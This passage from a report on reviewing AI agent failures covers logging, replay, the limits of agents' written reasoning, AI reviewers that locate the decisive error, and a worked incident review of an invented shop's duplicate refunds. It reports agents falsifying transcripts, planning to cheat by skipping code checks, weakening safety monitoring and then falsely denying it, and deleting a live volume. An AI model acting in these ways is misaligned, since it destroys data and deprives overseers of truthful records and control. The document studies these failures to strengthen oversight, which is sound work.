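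These records also have to last until someone discovers the failure. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage. The false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days. A customer that relied on its supplier's copy of the log and discovered a failure that late might have nothing left to review.

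Technical logs also leave out people's decisions about the agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations keep records of these too, including design changes after launch, documented safeguards, accepted risks and how requests get approved. In the refund case, a note written when somebody gave the agent permission to make payments might explain why nobody set a limit.

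Complaints also belong in the file. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The team might first learn of the second refund when the customer emails to ask about it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a fuller record helps. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked an AI reviewer to name the component responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable. With the full record, the reviewer found the exact step in 30% of the runs. That share fell to 19% without the inputs to each step, 23% without the description of the task and the system's setup, and 17% without either.

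Accuracy at finding the responsible component fell less without the missing information, from 66% to 54%. This makes sense because a reviewer can often guess which component failed from the type of mistake, but needs the details to find when it happened. The AI reviewers already knew the correct answer to the task, so the same percentages wouldn't apply to a human team. Still, the results give a team good reason to store inputs, which many logging tools could easily omit. Chen and colleagues captured the inputs with a small program that copied every message between the agents and the model, so they did not have to change the agents.

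### Actions, effects and motives

A transcript is good evidence of what an agent tried to do. If it contains a deletion command, the agent almost certainly issued that command, unless the file has been altered. It is weaker evidence of what the command did, because it contains only the tool's reply. A request can time out on the agent's side and still go through. After the PocketOS deletion, the backups appeared to be gone, and only Railway's own systems showed that they had survived.

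An agent's motive is even harder to establish. Suppose an agent writes "this is probably the staging volume" and then deletes a live one. The sentence suggests a mix-up, but the agent might have deleted the volume even if it had identified it as live. A reviewer should therefore write "the agent described the volume as staging and deleted it", and treat "the agent deleted it because it thought it was staging" as a hypothesis.

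A team needs the logs kept by the tools themselves, such as the database, the cloud provider or the email server, as a second source on both the agent's actions and their effects. These logs should be stored where the agent can't write to them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of some transcripts. An agent with no intent to falsify anything can still destroy the only copy of its log by wiping the disk that holds it.

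Tool-side logs can also contain events that never appear in the transcript. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show that the agent or its user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

But these logs usually identify a credential rather than whoever used it. If an engineer and an agent share a token, the provider's log can show that one of them used it to delete a volume at 14:02, but not which one. Teams can solve this with little effort by giving every agent its own credentials, but they have to do so before the incident.

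### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove an answer

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Experimenters can test whether this text accurately records why they acted. They give a model a question, add a cue that favours one answer, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, an accurate account of the reasoning would mention the cue.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models often chose (A) on the next question and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on models trained to reason at length. They added cues to the questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the options. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue about 25% of the time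 and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

At rates like these, silence about an influence is weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading web page influenced an agent, and the agent's reasoning never mentions the page. If such agents mention a real influence 25% of the time, and never mention one that had no effect, the probability that the page influenced the agent is still:

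(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

Written reasoning is more useful as evidence for what it contains than for what it leaves out. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, describe an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat in a test by skipping the automatic checks on its code. When an agent describes an unusual plan and then carries it out, the description is hard to dismiss. But Baker and colleagues also found that strongly penalising models for reasoning about cheating could teach them to hide it.

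The models in these experiments are now old, so the percentages aren't a guide to current systems. Incidents from 2026 suggest that newer models still disclose a good deal. For example, investigators could infer the main motive for the Hugging Face attack from the agents' written reasoning. That case can't be used to measure how often agents left out an influence, because nobody had planted one to check for.

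AI reviewers also depend heavily on an agent's written reasoning, whether or not it is accurate. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), three AI reviewers (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3) looked for a deliberately introduced error in 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. They found the right step in 56 to 59% of the runs, but in only about 11 to 15% after Xu and Gao deleted the agent's written reasoning. An AI reviewer will probably have trouble noticing when an agent's reasoning misrepresents what it was doing.

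### The agent as a witness

An agent's explanation after the event is weaker evidence than reasoning it wrote while working. The explanation is new text written in reply to a question, and a question such as "why did you break the rule?" already assumes that the agent broke it. The apology that PocketOS's agent gave its owner was a fitting response to an angry customer but may still be inaccurate.

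An agent may also deny something it did. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, and a team that had relied only on its answer would have got the basic facts wrong. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, and a single case doesn't show how common false denials are.

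An agent can still help the team overseeing it search a long record. It may be able to point to the file where it found a token or the message it treated as approval, either of which someone can check in a few minutes. The team should not accept the agent's word on anything the records don't confirm, especially why it acted and whether it did anything else. The team should save the original transcript before questioning the agent, so that the new answers stay separate from the evidence.

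### Trials of the after-action review for AI

Researchers at Oregon State University have tested debriefs of an AI agent directly. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the Army's format so that one person, the assessor, could judge an agent with the help of a facilitator. Their agent was not a language model. It played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two AI players buy troops and send them along two lanes to attack each other's bases. The review has seven steps:

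1. The facilitator explains the game and how the evaluation will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor predicts what should happen in the next rounds.
4. The assessor watches the rounds and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, and then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor decides whether to trust the agent with such decisions and what to change about them.
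7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for several decisions, the assessor looks back over all of them.

Step 3 may be the most useful for a team to copy, because it produces a written prediction before hindsight can distort anyone's memory of it.

In the first study, 11 students who knew this kind of game each worked through a match in a session of up to two hours. Many said the structure kept their thinking organised. Only one found it unhelpful, because they felt they could already understand the agent from experience with similar games. Nobody assessed the agent without the review, so these opinions don't show whether the format works.

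Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, added a comparison group. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI, and flipped a coin to decide who would use the review. Both groups watched the same agent lose a match. At two points in the match, participants looked for errors in a diagram of the agent's reasoning, which showed the moves it had considered, the results it predicted and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten faults, such as a prediction that the opponent would have two units of a certain type when it could produce only one.

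| Average per person | With the review (33 people) | Without the review (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who used the review did better on all ten faults. They found a larger share of the faults (effect size 1.12), and a larger share of their reports was correct (effect size 0.51), so they weren't merely calling everything a problem.

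Khanna and colleagues describe people who used the review as almost six times as likely as the others to find any particular fault, but the "six" is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 10% of one group and 40% of another find a fault, the second group is four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is (0.4/0.6) / (0.1/0.9) = 6. People who used the review found an average of 2.3 of the ten faults, nearly three times the 0.8 found by the others.

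It's unclear how much of the gain came from the questions, because the review group could also label the problems they found, had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, and spent significantly more time on the task. A long checklist with no facilitator might have worked as well. Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of their reports did not identify a fault. This may be partly because sessions had a time limit and the researchers deliberately did not define what counted as a problem.

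The diagram also showed these people part of the search that the game-playing agent had used to choose its move, so an error in the diagram was an error in the decision process. A team with a language-model agent lacks this advantage, because the agent's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to show how it reached its decision. The trial therefore supports asking structured questions when people look for an agent's errors, but it can't show that the same questions would work as well on a transcript. It also ended when people had found the faults, so nobody measured whether the agent or its users did better afterwards.

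### AI reviewers that look for the decisive step

A team with a very long transcript will probably ask an AI system to read it first, as METR's investigators did. Researchers test AI reviewers by giving them the record of a failed run and asking which agent was responsible and which step was decisive. In most of these tests, the decisive step is the earliest error that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed.

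Who&When, a 2025 test that later ones followed, contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, such as one that searches the web and another that does calculations. The simplest way to find the agent and step responsible for a failure is to give a model the whole log at once. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this with three recent models in *DeFA*, and the models identified the agent in about 62% of the runs but the exact step in only 15 to 18%.

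Their own method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what later steps did with it. In one run, an agent correctly retrieved a ranking of films, but another agent left out a film when comparing that list with a second ranking, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The method traced the wrong total back to the comparison. At best, it identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%.

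Scores are higher still on a newer and much larger test. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then introducing an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test includes only errors that turned a success into a failure, so the decisive step is known in advance. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time.

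The original error is much harder to find in long failures that arise naturally. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 such failures from coding, travel planning and other tasks, with an average of 156 steps. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps followed the original error. Their best method found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs and came within five steps in 37.4%.

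| Test and source of the result | Failed runs | Correct agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | 300 for the step and 89 for the agent, introduced errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 184, natural errors | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Full records with replay, Chen and colleagues | 220, natural errors | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Long runs, Zhang and colleagues | 1,140, natural errors | 51.1% | 24.1% |

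The table's rows differ in model, method, task and run length, so the table doesn't show how much each of these matters. On the long runs, a reviewer that always named the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40.3%, only 10.8 points below the 51.1% result. Zhang and colleagues also tried stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 of their runs, but no combination found the exact step more than 31.5% of the time. None of these tests included the strongest models available by the end of 2026, which may do better.

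### Why high scores can mislead

Xu and Gao found that introduced errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. They trained a simple program to score the words in each step separately, without access to the task or the rest of the run. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of the text-game agent and in 95% of more than 3,000 runs of another system, even though it couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one.

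Models trained on such data can learn a different shortcut. In the text-game runs, the way the researchers introduced the error caused the agent's written reasoning to stop at that point. Four models trained on these runs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, although the error was in the same place. Models without this training lost at most nine points.

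The difference between introduced and natural errors also appeared in a separate set of 163 failures. A word-based program found 65.7% of the introduced errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the introduced errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A company choosing a tool to review its agents should ask how the tool performed on natural failures and try it on a few of the company's own past incidents.

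### When people disagree about the decisive step

Low scores on natural failures partly reflect how hard the question is. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. Agreement was higher for shorter runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three annotators marked the critical error in each run. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

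Some disagreements about which step caused a failure come from different definitions. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it at step 7. Zhang and colleagues would name step 5, where the error entered. Chen and colleagues would name step 7, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores reviewers against several expert views of the same failure instead of a single answer.

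A debrief can identify more than one step to fix. Step 5 may need a better source of facts and step 7 a better check, and the team might want both. If two engineers name different steps, it is more useful to ask what change each has in mind than to argue about which step was the real cause.

The task may also be at fault rather than the agent, as was partly the case at OpenAI and AISI. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes an AI reviewer that can run code and tests while it investigates failed software tasks. Its best version, using GPT-5.2 Codex, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.83 against 0.93, on a similar scale). Weaker models tended to blame defects in the task for failures the agent had caused, which makes their findings a poor reason to excuse an agent. That bias would benefit a company that sells agents.

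Some evidence suggests that these diagnoses can improve later performance. Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written guidance for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual feedback. This study comes closer to testing learning from failure than most research on AI reviewers, but it used routine tasks that either succeed or fail, not rare incidents in a working company.

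At current accuracy, an AI reviewer that confidently names a single step in a long agent run as the cause of a failure is more likely to be wrong than right, so it is best used to produce a shortlist of possible causes. It should have the inputs as well as the outputs, and it should cite the steps behind each suggestion so that a person can read them and the steps around them.

### What replay can test

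Replay can test an explanation that the transcript only suggests. In the refund case, the team would restore everything to the moment before the second refund and run the agent several times with the same empty list. It would then let the original error message through, changing nothing else, and run the agent again. If the refunds stop, the faulty scaffolding becomes a much more likely cause. If they continue, passing on errors would not have been enough to prevent them.

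A single run of each kind proves little, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. The comparison also works only if everything else stays the same. To make that possible, a team has to save:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the system prompt, the user's instructions and the full history of the run up to the chosen step
- the scaffolding code
- the version of each tool, the agent's permissions, and the data, files and web pages that the agent could see

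Ezell and colleagues likewise specify using the same model version and runtime environment to reconstruct an incident. If a tool's state is hard to copy, as with a search engine, the team can save the tool's replies and play them back. This stops working if the agent sends a request that has no saved reply. For a tool that can delete data or spend money, the team needs a harmless copy, because replaying the incident with the real tool could cause a second one.

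Researchers already use the technique on a large scale. Who&When Pro relied on replays, and *AgenTracer* labelled failed runs by replaying them with changes to see which changes altered the outcome. In Chen and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer that could rerun the system from a suspected step found the exact step in 33.3% of the 220 failures, compared with 30.3% from the record alone, a difference of about seven failures. The modest gain suggests that replay is better for testing a good hypothesis than for finding one.

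If a supplier has updated its model since the incident and the failure no longer occurs in a replay, the team can't tell whether its new instruction worked or the new model would have behaved differently anyway. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old version. METR's investigators could not replay the attack on Hugging Face because nobody could run the main model any more.

Changes in the environment cause the same problem, and the team may make them itself. Within hours of an incident, somebody will revoke the token, restore the database and correct the instructions, so an agent that starts again in the repaired system never meets the conditions that led to the failure. The team should not delay urgent repairs, but copying the settings, files and permissions first, without any working credentials, lets it rebuild the old conditions later in a test system.

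Replay also covers only the agent's part of an incident. It cannot restore what an engineer believed when approving the second refund, and the engineer will find this harder to remember after watching the agent fail in ten replays. The engineer should therefore write down his or her account before the first replay.

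## A review procedure for teams that run AI agents, worked through one incident

This section returns to the invented shop whose AI support agent refunded an order twice because it received an empty list when a lookup failed. All further details are also invented. The shop sells kitchenware, and its agent answers customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to £100 without approval. A payment provider sends out each day's refunds at 17:00.

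On a Tuesday in March, the lookup tool reached its hourly limit at 14:05. Over the next 55 minutes, 120 customers asked about refunds that the shop had already made but that had not yet reached their accounts. In 109 of these conversations, the agent told the customer it could find no refund and passed the case to staff. In the other 11, it issued a second refund, and nobody noticed these payments, which totalled £640.

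On Thursday the tool reached its limit again, and eight more second refunds, worth £455, went into the day's batch. At 16:40 a payments clerk who was looking for something else recognised the name of a customer whose refund she had handled on Monday. She stopped the batch, so Thursday was a near miss. She then searched for similar cases and found those from Tuesday, which counted as an incident.

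A review of the two events has eight steps. No researcher has tested the steps as one procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Much of it comes from research on people, which applies to the team overseeing an agent but may not apply to the agent.

| Step | Main finding behind it | Strength | How it applies to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to review | Dillon and Tinsley found that people rate a near miss much like a success | Moderate: several experiments, mostly with imaginary hazards | Carries over to the overseeing team |
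| Preserve the records | Chen and colleagues found that AI reviewers located errors less often when inputs were missing | Moderate: one study of 220 failed runs | Direct |
| Build a timeline from logs | Keiser and Arthur found that objective records made debriefs more effective | Mixed: single experiments found no clear gain | Inferred, though logs probably matter more for agents |
| Record what people knew | Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was | Moderate for the bias; nobody has tested this remedy | Carries over to the overseeing team |
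| Hold the meeting | Two meta-analyses found that debriefs improve later performance | Strong on the benefit, weak on the best format | Inferred: most participants soon repeated a similar task |
| Choose corrective actions | Safety specialists rank system changes above reminders | Expert judgement | Inferred |
| Test the actions | The probability of a run of clean results follows from the fault rate | Exact, if the runs are independent | Direct |
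| Share the lesson | Ellis and colleagues found that people improved after watching someone else's review | Weak: one experiment with a computer game | Inferred |

### Choose what to review, and how deeply

It is better to choose events for review by what could plausibly have happened than by the size of the loss. If the shop reviewed only large losses, it would skip both events, because Tuesday's cost less than the staff time for a long meeting and Thursday's cost nothing. But the agent had no limit on the number of refunds it could issue. If the lookup tool had failed for 12 hours at Tuesday's rate, the agent would have issued about 144 second refunds, worth more than £8,000.

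How deeply a team reviews an incident should depend on how much harm it could have caused, whether luck prevented that harm, and whether anyone can already explain what happened.

| Event | Review |
|---|---|
| A check stops a known fault as designed | Log it and track how often it happens |
| A routine failure with little possible harm and an obvious cause | Ten minutes, led by the team itself |
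| Serious possible harm, a lucky escape or no clear explanation | All eight steps |
| Injury, a suspected breach of the law or damage to outsiders' systems | A formal investigation, with a debrief alongside it |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement, but a busy team is more likely to review small events if it has a lighter option. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide for hospital teams, describes debriefs of about three minutes or less, typically led by the team leader. The shop's two events need the full procedure because a clerk stopped the second one by chance.

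Reviewing an ordinary success now and then is also useful, since soldiers in Ellis and Davidi's study found more causes for their successes once they started discussing them. If the shop had closely reviewed one uneventful refund a month, it might have noticed how little there was to prevent the agent from issuing a second payment.

The shop can cover the Tuesday and Thursday events in one meeting because they had the same immediate cause. Whether to count a recurring failure once or several times is an open problem for incident databases, according to Sidhu and colleagues. In its own statistics, the shop should record one incident and one near miss so that it can track how often the fault returned.

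### Preserve records before anyone resets anything

The first step is to stop the harm. At 16:55 on Thursday, the shop's on-call engineer removes the agent's permission to issue refunds and leaves everything else as it is. If the shop also used agents to repair faults automatically, the engineer should pause those too, because they would overwrite the evidence. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, worries that such agents will make an outage worse by trying to fix it.

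The engineer then copies what a replay needs, including the model version and the lookup tool's raw replies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds items that are easy to forget, including the agent's memory, its budget for the task, its rules for recovering from errors and the point at which a person takes over. If the team doesn't record these and later gets a different result, it may attribute the difference to the wrong change.

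Even a careful copy may not reproduce a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) could reconstruct only 70 of 94 agent runs (74%). The others printed values that changed between executions. Saving the tools' replies avoids part of this problem.

The team also needs a record of what people could see. The engineer takes screenshots of the dashboard for Tuesday afternoon and exports the alert settings and approval rules in force that day. Without this record, nobody could show what the shift supervisor was looking at if somebody corrected the dashboard next week.

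Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars the provider of a high-risk system from altering it during an investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider has told the authorities first. The rule doesn't cover the shop's agent, but it makes sense for any team to investigate the causes before making such changes.

Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes bank details. The shop should limit who can open the copy and set a date for deleting it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect people, since attackers have recovered sensitive information from such data.

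### Build the timeline from logs before asking for opinions

One person who had no part in the events should write the timeline. It should contain actions and effects, each with its source, and leave out motives. For Tuesday, it might look like this:

| Time | Logs | What staff could see |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | The lookup tool starts to return errors | Dashboard reports normal lookups |
| 14:09 | The agent issues the first second refund, for £48 | One more refund in the hourly total |
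| 14:30 | The agent has passed 50 cases to staff | Queue at twice its usual length |
| 15:00 | The hourly limit resets and lookups work again | Queue starts to shrink |
| 17:00 | The provider pays the day's refunds, including 11 second ones | Daily total 4% above forecast |

The last column keeps the team from judging the supervisor by information that only the logs contained.

An AI system can help find the relevant passages, but the person writing the timeline should check them. In *Executable Prefix Values*, three AI judges examined 57 runs, 47 of which had failed, and all three agreed on the exact step in only three. The task was also hard for the two human annotators. Of 30 failed runs, one annotator saw no mistake in 11 and the other saw none in seven.

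*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a protocol that suits failures like the shop's. The paper covers 22 incidents in which an agent system went wrong while every automatic indicator stayed normal. Before any fix, reviewers had to reconstruct the timeline, to the minute where the logs allowed, and identify a trigger, an amplifier that spread the problem and a concealer that hid it.

In the shop, the trigger was the hourly limit. The amplifier was the rule that let refunds of up to £100 through without approval, and the concealer was the code that turned errors into empty lists, which also kept the dashboard looking normal. The paper doesn't compare the protocol with reviews that didn't use it. But looking for a concealer is useful, because a team that fixes only the trigger may be no better able to see the next failure. The "before any fix" requirement should not delay emergency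 measures, such as removing a permission.

### Record what each person knew at the time

While one person builds the timeline, everyone else who was involved writes half a page without seeing it. They answer four questions:

- What did you expect the agent to do if it could not find an earlier refund?
- What did you notice on Tuesday afternoon, and what did you make of it?
- Which checks did you believe were in place, and why?
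- What would have made you step in?

The engineer who wrote the lookup code explains that he made it return an empty list so that the agent would not crash. The head of customer service believed that the payment system blocked repeated refunds, because he had once seen it refuse one. The shift supervisor saw the queue double and blamed a recent sale, which had brought in many returns. She complained about this in a message at 14:34, so the review doesn't have to rely on her memory.

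Two support workers add information that is missing from the logs. On Tuesday, each took over several cases in which the agent had wrongly told a customer that no refund was available. Each apologised to the customers and assumed the problem was temporary. Neither knew about the other's cases, and the shop had given them no simple way to report a wrong statement by the agent.

The written accounts can't remove hindsight, because everyone has known the outcome since Thursday. No experiment has established how much writing first helps, but it takes only 15 minutes and stops the first confident speaker from changing what the others remember.

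### Decide who leads the meeting

For routine events, the team can lead its own debrief with a written guide and good logs. When rank, blame or conflicting interests could keep people from speaking, it should bring in an outside facilitator. The clerk and her colleagues could have reviewed Thursday's event themselves if it had been the only one and had involved no one else.

Tuesday's case is different, and several things about it would each justify an outsider. Until January, staff approved every refund above £20. The head of customer service then raised the limit to £100 because customers were waiting two days for their money, and all 11 second refunds were between £20 and £100. He also outranks everyone else in the meeting. The engineer is a contractor whose contract is up for renewal in April, and a representative of the lookup tool's supplier would prefer the fault to lie elsewhere.

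Keiser and Arthur's results for self-led teams support letting teams lead routine reviews, but nobody has tested whether an outside facilitator makes people more open after a serious failure at work.

The outsider should have run debriefs before and should have no say over anyone's pay and no stake in what the review finds. The shop asks a manager from its warehouse. A very small company could trade facilitators with another one. AHRQ has the team leader facilitate, which works for a three-minute review of a shift, but the shop's leader would be asking questions about his own decision.

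If no outsider is available, a colleague of the same rank as most of the group can lead, and the head of customer service can begin by describing his decision to raise the limit.

### Hold the meeting

The shop sets aside an hour on Monday. Everyone has had the timeline since Friday evening, after handing in their written accounts. The facilitator opens by stating the purpose and the rules:

"We're here to work out how the shop paid some customers twice and what to change. Nobody's pay or position depends on what you say. I'll note decisions and the role of whoever made them. A court could ask for these notes, so please stick to what you saw, did and believed."

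The questions go from the event towards the changes:

1. What did we expect the agent to do when a customer asked about a refund that was already on its way?
2. What did it do, and do the logs conflict with anyone's account?
3. Why did each second refund look acceptable to the checks we had?
4. What could the people overseeing the agent see at the time, and what did they reasonably make of it?
5. Why did this happen now and not before?
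6. What stopped the payments on Thursday, and would it stop them next time?
7. What went right in the 109 conversations without a second refund?
8. Where else do we treat a missing answer as a "no"?
9. What will we change, who will do it, and how will we know that it worked?

The list begins with general questions because Mete's student teams did at least as well with those as with extra prompts about teamwork. Question 5 comes from the protocol in *When Errors Become Narratives*. Khanna and colleagues' trial gives some support for using structured questions, though its agent only played a game.

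The most important fact, found through question 3, is that the payment system never added together the refunds on an order. It checked only that the order existed, that the refund was no larger than the price and that it was no more than £100, so a second refund of £48 on a £48 order passed. The head of customer service had once seen the system refuse a refund, but that was a single refund larger than the price of the order.

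The agent had also done the required lookup before every refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests measuring the share of required checks that ran in time, and on Tuesday the shop would have scored 100%. But the paper warns that this measure counts checks without testing whether they are sound.

For question 4, the facilitator shows the screenshot of the dashboard. The supervisor had little reason to suspect the agent, because a long queue after a sale is normal and the dashboard counted every empty list as a successful lookup. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends that an incident review also ask how the screen's design affected people's understanding of what the agent could do. In the shop, staff who took over a case saw "No earlier refunds found" where "Lookup failed" would have been accurate.

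The answer to question 5 is a combination of the faulty code, the £100 rule and the sale. The code had been in place since November and the rule since January, but the tool had never reached its limit until the sale brought in so many questions. Neither the code nor the rule had caused trouble on its own, so nobody had considered them together.

The procedure deliberately leaves out the question of what a sensible employee would have done. That question may help the team write a better instruction, but it is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Hochstein argues that people can anticipate their colleagues' behaviour because they know how people reason, while agents may pursue the same goal in ways no colleague would. A person who found no refund for ten customers in a row would probably suspect the lookup, but the shop's agent handled each conversation separately and had no way to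 notice the pattern.

### Keep discipline out of the room

Halfway through the review, the head of customer service asks the engineer why he didn't test the lookup code properly. The facilitator makes the question more useful to the team by asking instead what tests the shop asked for when the code went live. The shop hadn't asked for any tests involving errors.

The facilitator should have pointed to the shop's published list of punishable conduct at the start. If somebody describes knowingly ignoring a serious danger, the facilitator ends that line of questioning and leaves the matter to a separate investigator. The investigator should start from the logs and take new statements instead of using the debrief notes.

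The evidence for this separation is correlational, as in Edmondson's study of hospital units. But it concerns how people behave towards their managers, so there is no obvious reason it wouldn't apply when the event involved an agent. It is less clear how far people will trust the separation the first time a company tries it.

### Choose corrective actions

The team picks three changes that the shop can make itself and one request to its supplier.

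| Action | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system refuses any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above the price paid | Payments engineer | Attempt second refunds directly in a copy of the system |
| The lookup code passes errors to the agent, which hands the case to staff | The engineer who wrote the code | Replay with forced errors |
| Staff can mark a wrong statement by the agent with one click, and five marks in an hour alert the supervisor | Shift supervisor | Mark five invented cases and see whether the alert arrives |
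| Request to supplier: a warning before the lookup tool reaches its limit | Head of customer service | Reach the limit deliberately in a test account |

The payment rule is the strongest action because it works whatever the agent does and whatever the lookup returns. It compares total refunds with the price rather than refusing any second refund, because a customer may return two items from one order on different days.

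The team decides to keep the £100 approval limit. Lowering it would have caught Tuesday's refunds, but customers would again wait two days for their money, and staff with hundreds of approval requests a day might stop reading them.

Somebody also suggests writing "never refund an order twice" into the agent's instructions. This is easy to do but shouldn't be the main remedy. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined an agent system that adds a lesson to its guidance after each failure. The system failed 142 times over 500 tasks, and 115 of those failures (81%) were followed by at least one related failure. The study used a similarity score to identify related failures and did not compare the system with an agent that received no lessons. The lessons may therefore have prevented some mistakes, but they clearly did not prevent all of them.

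If the team can't agree on where to intervene, it can test the options. *ReplayRCA* (2026) resets an agent's environment to just before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue alone. It repeats this several times and measures how often the agent completes the task. The shop could replace the second refund with a search of the payment provider's records. If the agent then usually gives the customer the right answer, connecting it to those records may be worth the effort.

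### Test whether the fix worked

The payment rule is easy to test because it is ordinary software that should give the same answer every time. The payments engineer tries a few dozen cases covering each way of requesting a refund. The cases should include legitimate refunds, such as one for a second item from the same order, since blocking those would create a new problem. Once the rule passes, the shop can restore the agent's refund permission.

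The change to the lookup code is harder to test because the agent's response to the error message may vary. The team first reproduces the fault in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone. It restores the copy to the state just before one of Tuesday's second refunds, supplies the same empty list and runs the agent 20 times. The agent issues a second refund in two runs (10%), close to Tuesday's rate of 11 in 120 (9%).

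Then the engineer changes the code and runs the agent 20 more times without a single second refund. It is tempting to stop there. But if the change had done nothing and the rate were still 10%, the chance of 20 clean runs would be:

(1 − 0.10)²⁰ ≈ 0.12

A useless fix would therefore pass this test about one time in eight. The test is slightly weaker than that suggests, because the 10% is only an estimate. With two faults in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 32%. If the change made no difference and the two faults fell at random among all 40 runs, both would land in the first 20 about 24% of the time.

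To be 95% confident that the rate is below some level *p*, the team needs enough clean runs that a rate of *p* would produce such a result at most 5% of the time:

number of clean runs ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Clean runs | Chance of this result if the rate is still 10% | Rate the team can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 14% or more |
| 29 | 5% | 10% or more |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% or more |
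| 299 | Practically zero | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | Practically zero | 0.1% or more |

So 29 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the change helped, but the team needs 299 clean runs to claim that second refunds now happen in fewer than 1% of such cases. The team should choose the number of runs in advance. If one fault appears in the 299, the team can't run a few more until the result looks better. A team that decides beforehand to tolerate one fault needs 473 runs to make the same claim.

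Small batches of trials usually miss rare faults. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) made a tool fail at random at different rates. At rates of 0.1% and below, none of the 90 batches of 50 trials contained a failure. All batches at a given rate shared one random schedule, so the 90 batches amount to only three tests. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no failure.

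The team can test with far fewer runs by forcing the conditions for the fault. If lookups fail in 2% of the shop's conversations, a fault in 1% of failed lookups would affect only 0.02% of all conversations. The team would need about 15,000 clean ordinary runs to rule out such a fault, but only 299 clean replays if it makes a lookup fail in each one.

The arithmetic is valid only if the runs are independent and resemble future cases, and 299 replays of one conversation don't meet that condition. In *Executable Prefix Values*, an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded on all eight attempts for 77 tasks and on none for 28, so the result depended heavily on the task. The shop should use as many different conversations as possible, starting with the 120 from Tuesday.

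*ProbeAgent* (2026) extends this with sibling tasks, which are new tasks where the same error could occur but the details differ. If the error returns in enough of the siblings, *ProbeAgent* attributes it to the agent's behaviour. If it never returns in enough valid tests, the original task probably caused it. For the shop, siblings could include a failed lookup of a delivery address or a discount code. If the agent treats those failures as "nothing found" too, the problem extends beyond refunds.

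Every run also has to start from the same state. If the first replay leaves a second refund in the test ledger, the agent may find that refund in the next replay and behave correctly only because of it.

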